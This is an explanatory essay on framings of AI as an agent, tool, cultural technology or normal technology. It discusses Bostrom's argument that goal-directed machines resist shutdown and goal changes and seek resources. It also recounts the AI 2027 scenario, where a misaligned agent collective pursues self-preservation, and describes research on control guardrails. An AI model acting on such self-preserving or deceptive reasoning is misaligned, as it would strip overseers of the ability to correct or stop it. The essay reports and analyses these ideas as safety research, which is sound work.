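# AI as a tool, a cultural technology or a normal technology: three alternatives to picturing AI as an agent

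## The picture of AI as an agent and three framings that oppose it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field, and now the industry, that builds machines to do work that used to need human intelligence. Most current debate about it concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who explain these systems or propose policy for them usually compare them to something more familiar. Such a comparison is a framing when it leads people to apply conclusions about the familiar thing to AI. Without learning any new facts about AI, someone who hears that it is like electricity will expect it to spread slowly, workplace by workplace, under ordinary regulation, while someone who hears that it is like a new species will expect rivalry and start thinking about containment.

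Ethan Zuckerman examined the comparison between AI and electricity in *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), a column for the magazine Prospect. Electricity and the internet changed the world without creating a new species or forcing a thorough overhaul of law and politics, so if AI resembles them, it should not do so either. Zuckerman had sympathy for this argument but worried that the comparison also leads people to expect AI to behave as understandably as older machines do. AI can behave in ways that light bulbs don't. For about a day in May 2025, the chatbot Grok answered most queries, whatever their subject, with debunked claims about "white genocide" in South Africa.

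Critics still object to the words used for AI. In September 2026 US President Donald Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Sinha (2026) replied in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and derails law and policy. Sinha would rather call a language model a probabilistic text-prediction engine. That term accurately describes one step of how the model works, but it is also a framing, because it invites the conclusion that nothing built on text prediction could pursue a goal.

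Sinha argued against the agent framing, the view that AI is, or is becoming, a being that pursues its own goals. Three opposing framings are that AI is a tool, that it is a cultural technology like print or the library, and that it is a "normal" technology like electricity. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how AI works.

### From language model to AI agent

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one of the likely options, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating the process to produce whole paragraphs. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make the correct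 continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of the next few years, compares a model early in training to a bundle of reflexes, such as following "Pleased to meet" with "you". Predicting an internet's worth of text well takes much more than reflexes, so the model ends up with a large store of knowledge and the ability to write like almost any author, because both help with prediction.

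Before post-training, a model does little except continue text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens the tendencies that produced outputs human raters liked or a program verified as correct. Kokotajlo and colleagues described one way to give a model a lasting persona. Developers prompt the model with a description of a helpful and honest chatbot, collect its replies, and train it on those replies without the description. The model then writes as if the description were always in its prompt.

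*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no such preference, but on this account post-training typically gives it one. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the human ratings used in post-training as adding the judgement of tens of thousands of workers to the text that other people had already written. Both descriptions fit the procedure, and much of the disagreement over framings is about which matters more.

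An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing its own steps and using software to work on a set task. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a program keeps crashing. The model writes a short plan and then a command, say to open a log file. Since the model only produces text, separate software known as scaffolding carries out the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model runs again on the longer text and produces the next command, perhaps an edit to the code. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or someone stops it. Willison (2025) welcomed a shorter definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

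Running a model in this loop doesn't require changing its weights. The same model can answer a trivia question in a chat window and, with different scaffolding, work through someone's files for hours. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that even a model without post-training can be used this way, because when the input text includes a goal, the output approximates what a person with that goal would have written. So a claim that is true of language models may be false of the agents people build from them.

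### Thin and thick agency

Engineers readily call such a system an agent, while many philosophers would deny that it is one, but often the two groups are using the word in different senses. AI researchers use it without presupposing subjectivity or moral responsibility, as IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, noted in its report on a colloquium about agency. Philosophers usually mean a member of a moral and political community. Public discussion shifts from one meaning to the other, so "the system selected an action" becomes "the system intended it". *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) warns software engineers about the same shift with the word "agentic".

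Two terms distinguish the meanings of agency. The first, thin agency, means choosing actions that reliably lead towards a goal, whatever goes on inside the system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science, nearly all of them thin. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A stricter 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account does not require humanlike mental states. For example, a robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without having humanlike beliefs about the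 room. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, and grade a system by its autonomy, its efficacy, the complexity of its goals and the generality of its abilities.

Thick agency is having intentions, interests or a stake of one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard view in philosophy, which explains action through intention: something I do is an action if the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Whether an AI system could qualify then depends on what it takes to have a belief. Daniel Dennett holds that we can appropriately attribute beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and on that view there is no obvious reason an AI system couldn't qualify. Realists also require the right internal states, and it is far from clear that AI systems have them. A different school ties agency to self-maintenance.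 It counts a bacterium as a minimal agent because it works to keep itself in existence, and it excludes present-day machines. Thick agency is therefore not just a greater degree of thin agency, since a bacterium has a stake in what happens to it but can do almost nothing, while an AI agent may rewrite a company's software and, for all anyone knows, have no stake in anything.

Philosophers still disagree about thick agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes acting on beliefs and desires, endorsing them on reflection, and assessing them rationally, and holds that AI systems could come to do all three. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, answers that a language model's apparent intentions are borrowed from human text, and that drawing a word at random from a probability distribution is not choosing. A system without thick agency may still be unsafe. *Fully Autonomous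 AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) doubts that AI agents have agency in the philosophers' sense, but still opposes developing fully autonomous ones.

### The agent framing

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the agent framing an early and influential statement. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that technology would create entities with greater than human intelligence, a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought this far too optimistic. He argued that such a machine would no more be humankind's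 "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that locking it up would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The essay relies mainly on the comparison between species, and Vinge acknowledged that for what would follow the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

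*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave an argument that doesn't depend on the comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against attributing human drives to machines. An artificial mind need not care about food, status or survival. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach, because intelligence, in the sense of skill at prediction and planning, can serve more or less any goal.

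A machine whose sole aim is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown. It will also calculate more if it still has the same aim next year, so it has a reason to resist anyone who would change that aim. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help too. The list would be almost the same if the goal were to make paperclips or cure a disease. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that competent pursuit of almost any final goal tends to produce the same few intermediate aims. A modest goal may not prevent this. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if nothing else it might do was worth more to it. The argument doesn't require fear, ambition or consciousness, only thin agency, a goal that extends into the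 future and enough ability to see what would serve that goal.

Bostrom himself qualifies the thesis considerably. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence, one whose technology makes resources hard to gather may not benefit enough to justify the effort, and rivals of similar strength complicate matters further. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the thesis may hold only weakly, or may not apply to the goals that advanced AI is likely to have. I think the thesis is weakest on that last point. It concerns a machine with a lasting final goal, but an AI agent told to fix a bug may have no goal that lasts after the bug is fixed.

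*AI 2027* suggests where a lasting goal might come from. In the story, a fictional company trains a system named Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow domain where claims can be checked, training can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. Single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time and resisting would get in the way of the work. But the collective of copies develops the convergent aims of preserving itself and gaining resources, as corporations and bureaucracies do, "because it helps with everything else they want". Kokotajlo and colleagues offered this as a plausible story, with much guesswork in it. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*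 (2026), that they had accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for detail, and that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began.

Many who hold the agent framing also expect very fast change, but a person can hold either belief without the other. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summed up the fast view in three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. As evidence, Williams cited the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. This trend is good evidence that thin agency is growing, but it doesn't show whose goals the systems will pursue.

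### The three opposing framings

In the tool framing, AI is an instrument whose purposes come from its users. This is the oldest of the three framings, and the one Vinge was referring to when he put "tool" in quotation marks. Some people use it to describe existing systems, while others use it to propose building AI that informs or advises people and does not act by itself.

The cultural technology framing groups large models with writing, print and libraries. Shalizi (2025), a statistician, defined a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. Farrell and colleagues, including Shalizi, called the discourse about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived", and *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) called it a category error. They also liken models to markets and bureaucracies. Oddly, both sides use bureaucracies as an example.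 *AI 2027* uses them to illustrate how a collective can come to seek its own survival, whereas Farrell and colleagues treat them as something people easily mistake for an agent.

The normal technology framing comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they expect its large effects to take decades because people and institutions have to put it to use. Other critics of the agent framing disagree with them about how AI compares with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a comparison with steam and electricity, but Farrell and colleagues hold that the effects of a cultural technology differ markedly from those of either.

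### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their slogan is at once a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. The distinction is useful for every framing, because a framing can make one of these claims without the others. Vinge was only making a prediction in 1993, since no machine of the time fitted his picture. Farrell and colleagues describe today's large models and grant that some future system might be an intelligent agent. Someone who proposes to build AI as a tool is making a prescription, which would be unnecessary if AI could only ever be a tool.

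Descriptions, predictions and prescriptions call for different evidence. We can test a description against how present systems work and behave. To assess a prediction, we have to wait or extrapolate from trends. A prescription also depends on how bad a mistake would be, so someone who thinks the agent framing is probably false may still want precautions in case it is true. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that precautions have downsides too, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is in fact normal.

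They add in a footnote that their framing is about technology and society. How an individual user should think of a particular system, whether as a tool, an intern, a co-worker or a tutor, is a separate question. In *AI 2027*, which takes the opposing view, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest thinking of an early AI agent as "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". A programmer could follow that advice and still want AI regulated like electricity.

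## AI as a tool: a description and a design proposal

The tool framing can be a description of existing AI systems or a proposal to build systems that only advise people, which writers on AI safety call tool AI. Neither implies the other. Someone can regard today's AI agents as instruments and see no need for a human to approve each step, while people who expect AI to develop goals of its own may want tool AI for that reason.

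Suppose an online shop's checkout program crashes whenever a customer leaves the phone number blank. One AI assistant shows the shop's programmer a three-line fix, and the programmer types it in. A second shows the same fix beside a button and installs it when the programmer clicks. A third reads the crash reports, writes the fix and installs it while everyone is asleep. The description of AI as a tool fits all three, since as far as anyone knows they served only the shop's purpose of having a working checkout. The design proposal permits the first and rules out the third. Whether it permits the second depends on how much control the click gives the programmer.

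### Control and delegation in 1997

Software designers argued about this long before ChatGPT. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether people should operate software themselves or delegate work to it. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result within a tenth of a second and can undo it. He showed a display that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a treatment plan. Some odd lines turned out to be young people whom police had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Viewers could see the pattern at once, and he doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate it. His main concern was responsibility. He argued that people who can predict what software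 will do can take responsibility for it, whereas talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages them to blame the computer.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, wanted software that learns a person's preferences, takes the initiative and keeps running while the person does something else. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. Her group had built an online market in which a user could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and sell it within two months, and the agent would then haggle on its own.

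Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that users must be able to understand an agent, control it and bypass it, and that she had limited her agents to tasks in which a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He accepted that software may adapt itself out of the user's sight if its response stays predictable, just as a car engine adjusts to the temperature but the driver still knows what the pedal will do.

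Of the systems they discussed, Maes's CD seller is the most similar to the assistant that repairs the checkout overnight. Its owner set the price range and the deadline beforehand but didn't approve each offer, so a person can keep control without approving every action. But a bad fix could stop the shop's sales until morning, whereas a badly sold CD loses its owner only a few dollars.

### Karnofsky's map and Yudkowsky's reply

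Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, extended the idea of a tool to AI more capable than people. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected such AI to be an agent and worked on how to give it benevolent goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as its model. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and takes no further action. The driver can print the route, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps isn't designed to make drivers follow its route, so nothing in its design would lead it to trick them.

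Karnofsky reduced the difference between tools and agents to two lines of instructions. The first line, which they share, is to calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. In the second, an agent carries out A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, and so could leave out the acting. For instance, all three checkout assistants do the same calculation and differ only in what happens to the result.

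Karnofsky concluded that the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) He also answered some objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could specify what people should collect. It could help to design its successor in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds. If people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, he thought the remedy was security measures against them, since people that reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of benevolent goals.

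Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, replied the same year. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, objected that "calculate" hides most of the difficulty. Even Google Maps can't compare every possible route. To build such a program he would start from A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising partial routes first. For each place n that the search has reached, it computes

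f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the driving time so far and h(n) is an estimate of the time remaining, and it extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the fastest route. A programmer in a hurry can multiply h(n) by a weight greater than 1, which sends the search more directly towards the destination but weakens the guarantee. With a weight of 1.5 and a fastest possible route of 40 minutes, the program may return a route that takes up to 60.

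Most problems are harder than route planning because nobody can measure how far a half-finished plan is from success. The plan an algorithm produces then depends on which plans it can easily generate, as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To do this, they invented new algorithms and ran them on a cluster of computers. A planner that outperformed people at such problems would likewise have to do original research and write its own programs before it could show anyone a plan.

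Debugging is a small example of this. To find the three-line fix, an assistant usually has to run the checkout program, add code that records what happens and try out repairs. So even the assistant that only suggests a fix has taken many actions before the programmer sees the suggestion, though it can take them all on a copy of the shop's software.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plan. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people could not verify that the protein would fold as promised. Requiring the plan to be understandable creates a new problem, because the program then has to choose its explanation by the predicted effect on a reader. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease.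 The program meets the request at no cost by telling the patient that death is certain and near, which leads the patient to commit suicide.

Google Maps avoids this failure because its programmers don't score directions by how drivers feel about them. Language models are more exposed to it because post-training on human ratings has already selected their explanations partly for their effect on readers. Yudkowsky's objection therefore fits these models better than it fitted the software of 2012. The objection is weaker where people can check a result without trusting the explanation. A programmer can read three lines of code and run the shop's tests, but nobody can read a 50,000-line rewrite as carefully, and tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for.

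Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might be the best design but denied that it was the obvious one. He also rejected Karnofsky's claim that software normally advises people, arguing that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human advice because getting it is usually more trouble than it is worth.

### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen used that point about cost as half of a general argument against relying on tool AI. (The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the pressures on the people who build and buy AI.) The economic half uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with one slow step. If a person's work takes up a share s of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/s times faster.

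Suppose the assistant takes ten minutes to write the checkout fix and the programmer takes ten to review it. Dropping the review would double the speed. If a better model writes the fix in one minute, the total falls to 11 minutes, and dropping the review would make the process 11 times faster. As the AI gets faster, keeping the programmer involved therefore slows the process by a larger factor.

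The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill they would need to correct it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* describes the same danger in failed attempts to automate a whole job, which interfere with the expertise of the people who must step in. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to persist.

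The technical half of the argument is that a system learns more when it can choose its actions. Suppose a machine has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where "safe" turns into "unsafe". To locate it to within ε from random examples, the machine needs roughly 1/ε of them, or about 1,000 for an accuracy of 0.001. If it can choose its questions, it can ask about the midpoint, discard half the scale and repeat, which takes only about log₂(1/ε) questions, or ten for the same accuracy. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games. Gwern added that an agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough data to learn when to refrain, the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

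This half of the argument uses a broad definition of action. Gwern's list includes a neural network's choice of which parts of its input to focus on, which changes nothing outside the computer. The examples are good evidence that advanced AI will choose among many intermediate steps, but much weaker evidence that it needs access to a live checkout, since an assistant can learn by trial and error on a copy.

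AI trained on prediction also became more general than the argument would suggest. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an online discussion from before agents became common products, one commenter called both camps "fairly wrong", finding the models of the time far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but "extremely non-agentic".

The economic half has done better. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025, and Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code a month later. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes such products to user demand. In October 2026, Unger and Narayanan described automating human labour as Silicon Valley's dominant programme for AI in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They opposed that programme and reported that a small but growing number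 of businesses were turning away from it after disappointing results.

So Karnofsky's default picture was a poor prediction of what companies would build. His claim that programmers can separate calculating from acting has held up well, since a language model acts through its scaffolding. But this separation also makes a tool easy to turn into an agent. As some of Karnofsky's readers objected at the time, anyone who has the tool needs only to add the line of code that carries out A.

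### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed using many limited systems to provide the abilities of a powerful agent. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) summarises his model, "comprehensive AI services". One service might supply a model of the world, another plan and another make decisions, while others develop and train new services. Each has limited resources and pursues only a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent.

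For the checkout, separate services would sort the crash reports, write the fix, test it and install it. No single system would look after the shop's software month after month, because such a system might come to treat its own survival as a means of doing that job. The shop would lose some of the benefits of such a system, such as its ability to notice that this week's crash comes from last month's repair. Drexler expected narrow services to win commercially despite the advantages of agency.

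But four bounded services run in sequence can change the shop's software overnight without anyone's approval, just as one agent can. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, adds that people who know how to build well-behaved AI from such components could probably build misaligned agents by the same methods. Drexler had not denied the danger, and the comment quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

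### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed the most detailed current design for a tool AI, which they call Scientist AI. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and the ability to act in the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and act only by giving estimates. Given a question and a possible answer, it would estimate the probability that the answer is true. It would keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder for the system to carry out a plan over many of them.

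*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how training could produce such a system. An ordinary language model may pick up human aims and deceptions from its training text along with the facts. Under this proposal, developers would first relabel the data, so that "the fix is safe" becomes "a programmer wrote on 3 May that the fix is safe". The system must then estimate separately whether the fix is safe. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. If a forecast came true only because people believed it, the system would get no reward for having influenced them.

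Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and Bengio and colleagues proved a limit on the probability of that:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group all the predictors that training could start from by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The proof doesn't give values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of danger, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. The safety case depends on those two arguments much more than on the algebra, and they need testing on a real system. The paper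 specifies what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

A pure predictor can act as a guardrail for an agent that repairs the checkout, though it won't make the repair itself. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)) for a probability p, with and without the proposed action. Suppose the shop has a 0.1% chance of losing orders tonight without the agent's fix and a 2% chance with it. The difference in log-odds is about 3, so if the shop has set a limit of 1, the guardrail blocks the fix. *AI Safety* (2026) also uses a software patch as its example, and adds an intermediate outcome, in which the action waits for further checks or human approval. A single installation could then apply safe fixes without asking, hold doubtful ones for a programmer's approval and block the rest.

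*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no checker that always gives a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can be right about every agent. The proof constructs an agent that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite, making a harmless request if the verdict is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe". The theorem doesn't show how often a checker would err on the agents people build. A guardrail that estimates the risk of individual actions, and can abstain, may still prevent a lot of harm.

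The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. Such an agent would not be difficult to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how someone could ask the system what to do to achieve a goal, do it, report the result and ask again. The paper also acknowledges that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, so its case for Scientist AI includes a case for regulation.

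### Legal limits and augmentation

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would rely on law more directly. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argued that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow a narrow system to act alone, as a self-driving car does, and a general, intelligent one to work under close human direction. To prevent all three from being combined, he proposed caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, backed by strict liability for developers. People would have to do without AI that could take over a whole job, such as running a shop as well as repairing its checkout. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* objects above all to agents that write and run their own code beyond preset limits.

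People often reply to any such limit that somebody will build the agents anyway. Karnofsky's readers argued about this in 2012. One compared agents to the atomic bomb, which no appeal for restraint would have stopped. Another answered that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed for lasting fallout, but conceded that bombs need massive infrastructure while an agent might one day need only know-how. For the same reason, Aguirre's caps could work while the most capable AI needs large data centres, but would stop working if better methods let small groups build it on ordinary machines.

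Unger and Narayanan accept agents and grant that automation is sometimes good, but they object to opacity. They want "white box agents" that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that people can intervene during the work. In a thought experiment, open-source software never existed, and coding agents learned to produce finished programs in machine code instead of readable source code. If such an agent fixed a website's checkout, a programmer could only accept or reject the new version, without being able to read what they were approving. Because real coding agents write source code, the programmer can change one line of the fix and keep the rest.

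Extending this to other work requires records of how people do that work. Programmers have left huge public archives that show each step, while lawyers and doctors have not. Unger and Narayanan point out that companies are now collecting such records, often to automate the jobs. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues also want researchers and funders to turn from autonomous AI to systems that support human cooperation, and they cite Wikipedia as a success of that approach.

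Collaboration between people and AI takes time. Unger and Narayanan call for faster models, comparing a slow one to a conversation partner who leaves the room for 20 minutes before each answer. By Amdahl's law, however, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay as the model gets faster, which strengthens the economic case for removing the person. The case for augmentation therefore has to rest on quality, in work where a human contribution is worth the delay. According to The Atlantic, a system also can't automate and collaborate at once in the same task, so designers and users have to choose.

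### Who decides

A system that only gives advice can still determine what happens. Google Maps controls no cars, but as Gwern noted, it changes traffic because so many drivers follow its directions. Sending each driver the quickest way can slow an area down for everyone. A driver who never looks at the alternatives has in effect left the choice of route to the people who wrote the rule for scoring routes.

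The tool framing correctly describes the shop as supplying the purpose for all three checkout assistants, but it leaves open who chooses the fix, who can refuse it and who can undo it. A programmer makes a decision when reading three lines before clicking, but leaves it to the assistant when approving the two-hundredth fix of the day unread. The shop might keep more control than this over an overnight assistant that is allowed to change the order forms but not the payment code, and must restore the old version if errors rise.

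Maes suggested during the 1997 debate that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague had photographed the event with it, and almost all the pictures were unusable because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman accepted part of the responsibility because he had not explained the camera, assigned part to the colleague, and thought the manufacturer might deserve some because the design gave no warning. When an overnight fix breaks a checkout, liability law has to divide responsibility similarly among the shop, its programmer and the company that built the assistant.

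## AI as a cultural technology: libraries, print, markets and bureaucracies

An ordinary tool involves a maker and a user, but a language model also depends on the millions of people who wrote its training text. The cultural technology framing starts from those writers. Its best-known statement is a March 2025 article in *Science* by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that a large model gives people a new way to use what others have recorded.

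### Gopnik's library

Gopnik made this argument before ChatGPT existed. In a July 2022 Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), she wrote that "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories" for understanding language models. People were then arguing about whether models such as GPT-3 were clever or secretly stupid. Gopnik compared this to asking whether the University of California's library is intelligent. The library contains far more knowledge than any of its readers, but nobody thinks of it as an agent with plans.

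Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) set out the idea in an academic paper, *Imitation versus Innovation*. They described models as technologies that help people pass on knowledge, and compared them with children, who also discover things for themselves. How far models can do this too is an empirical question.

People have long worried about mistaking text for a mind. UC Tech News' *Rethinking AI* reports Gopnik's comparison with Socrates, who complained that written words "seem to talk to you as though they were intelligent" but repeat themselves when questioned. A chatbot is a harder case than a scroll because it answers follow-up questions. Anyone who compares it to a library has to explain how a collection of people's writing can produce a reply that none of them wrote.

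### The argument in Science

Farrell and colleagues begin with the human ability to learn from other people's experience. Speech let people learn from others in the same place, and writing, print and film let them learn from people who were far away or dead. As the material piled up, people needed ways to find things in it, such as libraries, newspapers and search engines. By about 2000, people had digitized nearly all of it, which later allowed developers to train models on it.

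Training turns this material into a statistical summary of which words tend to follow which. The summary captures patterns as well as particular documents, so people can use it in ways a library catalogue doesn't allow, such as rewriting a plain argument in flowery metaphors. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter. The exact letter isn't in the training data, but thousands of applicants have written similar ones, and the model adapts their common pattern to this applicant's details. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the applicant is dealing, through a machine, with all those earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. The connection is real in that someone with access to the model and its training data can, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, trace an output back to individual source texts.

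Farrell and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent would need to perceive a changing world, act on it, revise its beliefs about it and set itself new goals, as people and other animals do. Cultural technologies spread what is learned this way, but they would have little worth spreading if nobody found out anything new. Farrell and colleagues held that large models lacked these abilities and that making the models bigger would not supply them. Developers were trying to build something of the kind into some other systems, for example in robotics, but those systems were still far from what humans can do. They saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have these abilities one day.

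They objected that the debate about agents misdescribes large models and distracts people from the problems that earlier cultural technologies caused, such as whose work disappears and who profits. A reader can accept either objection without the other. Someone who expects dangerous agents within a few years may still agree that the ownership of models deserves more attention. Someone else may accept that a model is a summary of human culture and still worry about the agents people build from it.

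The description also fits some kinds of training better than others. Human ratings add people's judgement to a model, but when a program checks the answers, the reward depends on whether an answer works, even if no one has written it down before.

### Shalizi's card catalogue

Shalizi put the case more bluntly on his blog. He was among the last students to learn to use a library's card catalogue, the drawers of paper cards that directed readers to books. He wrote that worrying about language models growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues "going feral".

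His reason is that a prompt such as "Dear hiring manager" selects the continuations that tend to follow those words. Telling the model to be an agent likewise selects the kind of text that follows a description of an agent, which Shalizi says is not the same as being one. Most prompts have no exact match in the training text, so the model draws on contexts that it treats as similar, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing lets the model respond sensibly to prompts that nobody has written before, but it also makes the model miss differences that it treats as unimportant.

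Shalizi also denies that language models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. A thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near a set point. Shalizi is right about a model that writes one letter, because it doesn't correct its work in this way. But an AI agent that edits a program, runs the tests and edits again until they pass does. Such an agent has at least as much thin agency as a thermostat, though it may still have no beliefs or desires.

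Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun to describe what models do provide. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them, whereas intellect is the stock of methods and conventions they leave behind. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it use it every day. Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all of our formulas and templates, so they offer stored intellect on demand. This could be very valuable, because templates are useful. Scientists, for instance, lay out their papers in the same way so that a reader can quickly find which chemicals they used.

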